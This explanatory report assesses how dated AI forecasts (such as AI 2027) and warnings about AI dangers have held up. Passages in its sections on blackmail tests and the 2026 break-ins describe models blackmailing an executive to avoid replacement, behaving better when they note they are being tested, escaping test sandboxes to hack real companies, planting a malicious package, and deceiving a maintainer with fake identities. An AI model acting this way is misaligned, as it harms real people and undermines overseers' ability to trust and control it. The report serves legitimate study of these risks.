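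A failed warning therefore seems to do more damage than a failed promise when people have acted on it, especially when the action hurts someone. A warning that everyone ignores does its author little harm if the predicted danger never comes. The French vaccination figures suggest that the damage can last for years and spread to related advice, a stronger effect on public behaviour than any that can be traced to promised cures that arrive late.

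An agency that fails to warn of an epidemic will also be blamed for the deaths, while nobody blames a scientist for failing to promise a cure that later arrives. A scientist who has exaggerated a treatment's prospects can safely be told to promise less. Telling WHO to warn less after the 2009 flu pandemic would have been bad advice, because in the spring of 2014 it was too slow to raise the alarm about Ebola.

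## How have dated forecasts about AI turned out?

Unlike flu experts, who were warning about a virus that already existed, people who warn about AI are often describing systems that nobody has built, so lawmakers want to know when those systems will arrive. Enough of the predicted dates have now arrived, or nearly arrived, to show how well forecasters have done. But reporters and officials often misread a timeline long before its date arrives, usually because they mistake the most likely year for the expected one.

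### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability for the arrival of AGI like this:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| Later | 50%, spread thinly over many years | 100% |

Her most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, but in the same forecast her median, the date by which she thinks there is an even chance of AGI, is the end of 2030. A newspaper that reports "expert predicts AGI in 2027" is attributing to her a claim she thinks is 85% likely to be wrong.

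Her median will also move later. If 2026 ends without AGI, she has to spread that year's 5% over the later years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 then falls to about 47% (45 ÷ 95), so her median moves to 2031 or beyond, though she has learned only that an unlikely thing didn't happen. A shift of a few months therefore doesn't mean she made a mistake, but a shift of several years at once means she has changed her mind.

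### "AI 2027"

The best-known dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its own programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. In one of the two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they had tried to be concrete, even though this meant describing one possible future among many.

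Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because of a 2021 essay on what AI would look like up to 2026. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario with him, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay read four years later like a garbled but reasonable history.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the 2027 timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story in 2027, which they say was still their most likely year. In November 2025, they added a note to the front page explaining this. In their non-profit the AI Futures Project's post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they say they had stressed their uncertainty from the start, but concede that they hadn't displayed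 their medians prominently, and people were always going to remember the year in the title.

The table shows their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures include the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
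|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022, about two and a half years away at the start of 2025, and almost five years away in January 2026. Newspapers kept saying that stem cell therapies were five to ten years away, and a reader in January 2026 could fairly have suspected Kokotajlo of the same habit. But Kokotajlo and Lifland published a reason for most of their changes, which the newspapers never did for their unchanging wait. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier because programming agents had improved faster than they expected.

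### How people read the revisions

The press reported the January 2026 figures under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some had also mistaken the default forecast on its website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

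Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in October, after it had been corrected, writing in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2034 in January. According to Kokotajlo's own record, he had moved it from 2028 to December 2030 and had since brought it forward again.

Vice President JD Vance read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When Kokotajlo acknowledged that events were running behind the scenario, Marcus described Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as furious at having been misled (*The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*).

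Earlier, in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because several American companies were competing closely and no single model had raced ahead. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that "this could change". He was criticizing more than one scenario, but *AI 2027* placed runaway progress more than a year after he wrote.

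### How close the scenario came

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's numbers for 2025, such as test scores and revenue, with what happened. They estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they and their colleague Brendan Halstead had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a year of progress in the story would take sixteen months.

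They are judging their own forecasts, but they do list their misses. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. They also expected AI companies to have better security by then, and AI to matter more to the public. They underestimated how much AI companies would earn, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest one by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

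Then, in November 2026, they returned to their original year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. All six authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

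Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They had spent much of 2025 moving their dates later, but the speed-up came sooner than they expected. They subtitled the November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is easy to misread in the same way as before.

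### What company leaders said

Company leaders have made bolder forecasts about shorter periods, and the deadlines for several have passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, an essay that first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "dead wrong", and the forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole. That October Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He might have been right if he had limited the forecast to those companies in March.

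The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster programmers work, either. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold. A METR study had measured a speedup of 4% to 20%, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". Two years later, in April 2026, even Kokotajlo thought that AI matching top experts across the board was about three years off. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more careful, writing in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" enter the workforce that year and change companies' output. Programming agents did, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Other occupations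 changed much less, but because Altman wrote only that this "may" happen, his forecast would not have been wrong either way.

Another of Anthropic's forecasts is nearly due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction, tried to define its terms well enough to test it, and estimated the chance of it coming true at about 6%.

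Dated forecasts about AI have mostly predicted developments too early, but often not by much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He found that leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

### Forecasters who expected too little

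Many independent forecasters erred the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

Participants predicted when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Participants also predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI had reached by mid-2025, and the experts 21.4%.

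A forecaster who gives an outcome a 2.3% chance and then sees it happen may just be unlucky. Repeated misses in the same direction look more like a mistake about the pace of progress. The questions were not independent, though, because faster progress would have made the forecasts on all of them wrong.

AI researchers did no better on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who writes about AI progress for a living and expects it to be rapid, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Gary Marcus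 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd also joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which makes regular predictions about AI. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel forecast. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact.

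Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other reviews are kinder to forecasters:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. People expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.
- Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey of 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, six years after they answered it, and judged them "just right" overall.
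- An older study for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in a prize tournament had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So their worst errors were about what AI can do, especially in mathematics. The same forecasters would have been a reasonably good guide for someone planning for unemployment in 2026.

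### Is progress speeding up?

Whether the November forecasts are too early depends partly on what happened inside the companies in 2026. A company first trains a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

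This is the most dramatic evidence that progress has accelerated, but some of it has a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. The data fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4 by this measure, despite coming out almost three years later and being far more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

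Loss also doesn't account for the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write programs. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale and measures finished models. Its growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the index at 161 and its growth at about 15 points a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR sees no break in the index like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

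A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, raises a more awkward problem for the new forecasts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the speed-up at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up is an overestimate, and 2027 is probably too early, since Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else.

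The forecasters who expected slow progress were still wrong. Even at the steadier rate of progress on Epoch's index, AI has reached results in mathematics that most of them thought were decades away.

### Did the short dates backfire?

According to Marcus, predictions that language models would soon change the world sped up AI development by giving the companies free publicity and helping persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. His main example is the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who fell out with Amodei after Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

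Marcus offers a plausible mechanism but no evidence of what influenced the officials, and he says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible for Hegseth's aggression. The companies were making similar claims with far more money behind them. His case also depends on the forecasts being badly wrong, a premise that looks weaker after 2026. In summer 2025 he saw no sign that AI could compete with human scientists outside menial work.

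His political argument doesn't depend on that premise, though, because an accurate short timeline could start a race just as easily as a mistaken one. Lawfare observed in a reply to an earlier forecast that if superintelligence is three years away, governments "can justify nearly anything" to get there first.

Preparation takes time, so a warning has to come early to be useful. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* argues that shorter expert timelines make today's policy decisions disproportionately important. Suppose a government needs three years to write, pass and enforce a law on AGI. If it starts at the end of 2024, the law will be ready at the end of 2027, when the spread at the start of this section gives a 20% chance that AGI will already have arrived. If it hears only the median, the end of 2030, and so starts at the end of 2027, that chance rises to 50% by the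 time the law is ready. A forecaster who gives only her median therefore leaves out the years that matter most for deciding when to begin.

Marcus accepts much of this. He wants far more work on AI safety and says that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time. But he objects to presenting the early years as the expected ones, which a title like *AI 2027* makes easy to do.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Since August their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as the technology allows. If governments took their advice, 2027 could pass without an intelligence explosion, and nobody would know whether the forecast had been right.

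## How have warnings about AI dangers held up?

Few of the best-known warnings about AI include a date, so they are harder to judge than the forecasts of AGI. But several are specific enough about the danger that later events count as evidence for or against them.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists feared misuses such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company published samples of the model's text but no study of how anyone would misuse it. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

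Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics who work on language as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for media attention. The EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had used the full model while academics could not study it, and that one headline had read "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

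OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the releases, explains that the time between them allowed study of each version's risks and benefits. Meanwhile, two computer scientists from Brown University built their own copy of the full model. When OpenAI released the full version that November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers found the full version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

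The warning about GPT-2 was therefore close to a false alarm, but the broader worry was sound. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much better models, though none of the campaigns had gained much of an audience. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", which still seems fair. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that researchers needed to practise handling dangerous work before they had to do it for real. Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2019 announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which held back a model of its own in 2026.

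### Two public appeals in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose paper on AI's harms the letter cited, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored present harms such as the exploitation of workers.

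No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk started an AI company that same year. Developers have since released many models far more powerful than GPT-4, and civilisation has not collapsed. The letter asked for time to write safety rules and did not predict a disaster within six months, so the critics who sometimes call it a failed prediction are mistaken, even if a pause was a bad idea.

The Center for AI Safety's statement that May, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, is harder still to test. It is 22 words long and gives no probability, date or mechanism for policymakers to check. Its authority came from its signatories, who included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because it was so short, people with quite different worries could all sign it.

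Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Late that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at 5%. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% expects humanity to survive, so survival alone will never show that the estimate was wrong.

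### Blackmail in the laboratory

By 2025 researchers were looking for dangerous behaviour directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and leading models from Google and OpenAI did so in most of their runs.

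Critics called the scenario contrived, and Lynch and colleagues partly agreed. They had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case outside the laboratory. They also found that Claude attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A sceptic can argue from this that the model's behaviour depended on how it read the story, but the gap is also a concern, because if a model behaves better when its reasoning mentions a test, testers would see its best behaviour.

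In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared this research to 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions, and described behaviour in human terms that the evidence did not support.

Less dramatic tests gave lower figures. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information, in 13% of their tests. Extra training cut this to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised more often that it was in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

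### Novices and biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might give would-be biological attackers the knowledge they lacked, which would let many more people carry out large attacks. The three years ended in July 2026.

Researchers can test part of the claim that AI helps people carry out biological attacks by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, did this with small teams planning a fictional attack and reported in 2024 no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 100 biologists and students and found small gains from using AI that could have been due to chance.

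The results had changed by May 2025. Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model would help a novice, so it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to exclude a moderate benefit.

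These trials are evidence against the strong form of the warning for the models they tested. They can't show how much the models of December 2026 would help, and those are far better at science. Any long laboratory trial will have this problem while models improve so quickly. Such a trial also can't measure the danger from someone who already has some training and needs help with only one step.

### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos

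On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public because it was too good at hacking. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that others would soon have similar models and that the damage to economies and public safety could be severe. It gave eleven large partners and more than 40 other organisations access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their software first.

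Anthropic offered much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It published technical details of flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company had it in April.

Critics still found plenty missing. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety, told Mashable that Anthropic had not given the rate of false positives, a comparison with existing tools or the amount of human checking. She also questioned whether the company was trying to attract investment. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized a supposed test of the Firefox browser in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model. Anthropic had tested only the browser's JavaScript engine, without its usual protections, and an earlier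 Claude model had already found the bugs. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected to the alarm in the press, including a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman.

Independent testers resolved much of the dispute. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version later completed both of AISI's simulated attacks.

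Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting one. From about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but companies had also started spending much more on looking for them. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

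Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and this seems right. Anthropic had good evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws, but it hadn't shown the leap it also claimed in finding them. The predicted damage is harder to assess, because Anthropic's partners spent the following months repairing their software. By October the company was offering a later Mythos model to approved security professionals, so Mythos was released in stages too.

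Outsiders can't always run such checks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more advanced Mythos 5, because its safeguards blocked some of their questions or sent them to a weaker model. Safeguards against misuse can make a company's claims about its own model harder to verify.

### The break-ins of 2026

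On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had used an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented incident" in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted.

The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the environment connected. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into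 a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than the models, but revised that view in September after finding a fourth incident and replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run. Stronger hints that the target was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

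AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident in late July, during a hacking exercise run 122 times with safety filters off and internet access deliberately on. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

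Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI warned that its set-up had contributed to the behaviour, and that it couldn't say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks in replays of the scenario.

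Summerfield and his colleagues at AISI had criticised laboratory evidence of scheming, and a year later AISI found deception in one of its own tests. Their criticism still partly applies, since this was also a test and the model had been assigned to hack, but the model tried to fool real people. The behaviour also only partly resembles that in the blackmail tests, because the 2026 models were trying to complete an assigned task, and neither AISI nor Anthropic found them trying to avoid being replaced.

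Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Attacks by people using AI

People were also using AI for cyberattacks. In June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models specialized for such attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). In September, Anthropic said that one person could now run the kind of operation that had needed a government's resources (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). Attackers were using AI agents to scout targets, break in and steal data, according to CircleID's *Cyberattackers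 Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports*.

Government agencies soon gave similar evidence. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator does not count those separately. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

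The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access to other models. So the predicted surge came within months, but the attacks were more ordinary than the talk of extraordinary models had suggested.

### Which warnings came true?

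| Warning | Verdict by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more common (2026) | Borne out | British, Japanese and American agencies report a rise |
| Claude Mythos is a leap in hacking ability (2026) | Borne out for exploiting flaws, unproven for finding them | AISI and Epoch AI tested or reviewed it |
| Models may deceive people to reach a goal (2025) | Borne out in tests that reached real people; not shown in ordinary use | AISI's incident in July 2026 |
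| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release at once (2019) | Not borne out | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| AI will enable many more biological attackers by mid-2026 (2023) | Not borne out by its date | Trials with earlier models found little practical help |
| Humanity may lose control of AI or die out because of it (2023) | Not yet testable | No date, and the systems concerned may not exist yet |

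The warnings in the top half of the table are mostly recent and rest on much better tests. They also concern abilities that companies and governments could measure directly. The 2023 appeals concern what AI might do once it is far more capable, which a hacking test can't determine.

### Can a company warn about its own product?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its Mythos warning, because saying that a model can outdo nearly all human hackers also advertises to customers and investors that it is very good at programming. The company had already decided to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free use ran out. But it also gave up sales by keeping the model from the public, and invited regulation by calling it dangerous.

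Anthropic had to tell three organisations that its models had broken into their systems, which is unlikely to win customers. The analyst Chirag Mehta still saw a sales pitch in the disclosure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes his mocking paraphrase of the company's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

Other critics accuse the companies of playing danger down. Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account of the July attack with the short list from OpenAI, whose models had carried it out. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report when its review was complete. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In April 2026, around the time a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he was asking people to tone down the debate. Platformer's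 *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it.

Both charges make sense, because a company gains from warning about what its model can do and loses from admitting that it can't control the model. Anthropic's mistakes fit this pattern. In April it claimed more than it had shown about the model's skill, and in July it blamed the test set-up for the model's behaviour too quickly. The July mistake is more like the problem with James Wilson, whose stake in Genovo gave him a reason to play down side effects. Two mistakes by one company are weak evidence, though, and Anthropic corrected the second one itself.

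The pattern still suggests that an outsider's check is most useful for claims about failures of control. AISI and Epoch AI could check a claim about ability within weeks or months, but the evidence for a failure of control is in the company's own records, which outsiders can't examine unless the company shares them. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and staff may share confidential information with the investigators. This access is a better answer to suspicion than another statement from the company.

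### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount predictions of AI danger because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". If he is right, the advocates who made those predictions have caused a cry-wolf effect.

The best reply to critics is that most of the famous warnings were requests for precautions, not claims that the next model would be catastrophic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the critics to villagers who see no wolf, object to posting a boy to watch for one, and then accuse him of crying wolf. Many of the dates people did give, such as Hinton's, are also still years away, and even someone who warns carefully will often look wrong.

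These replies don't cover every case. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if they went seriously wrong. By Epoch AI's estimate, Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and nothing terrible had happened. Although the proposal wasn't a prediction, a legislator who remembers it could reasonably question the next threshold.

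Other advocates avoid the problem by giving no dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI could improve itself rapidly and then overpower humanity, has repeatedly declined to say when. This may be honest, since nobody knows the date, but it also means his warning can never be shown to be a false alarm. If he named signs that should appear first, others could at least check whether events were moving in the direction he expects.

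Hacking in 2026 is the strongest evidence against the charge that warnings about AI are false alarms, although it concerns a much smaller danger than extinction. A hospital's security chief who remembered the warnings about GPT-2 might have dismissed the Mythos announcement in April as advertising and put off patching the hospital's software. By November, attackers were using AI to find hospitals with unpatched software.

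## How do lawmakers and voters respond to warnings about AI?

Researchers have run several experiments on how the public reacts to warnings about AI, some with thousands of people, but very few on the officials who would have to act. The evidence on officials comes mostly from surveys, accounts by people who lobby them, and the political record.

### What warnings do to the public

Critics of the 2023 appeals argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI threatening humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In the two experiments that measured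 it, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The headlines didn't consistently make people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment was larger and showed no such drop. People thought present harms were more likely than extinction whatever they had read. This is good evidence about readers' opinions, but the critics also worried about research money and lawmakers' time, which an online survey can't measure.

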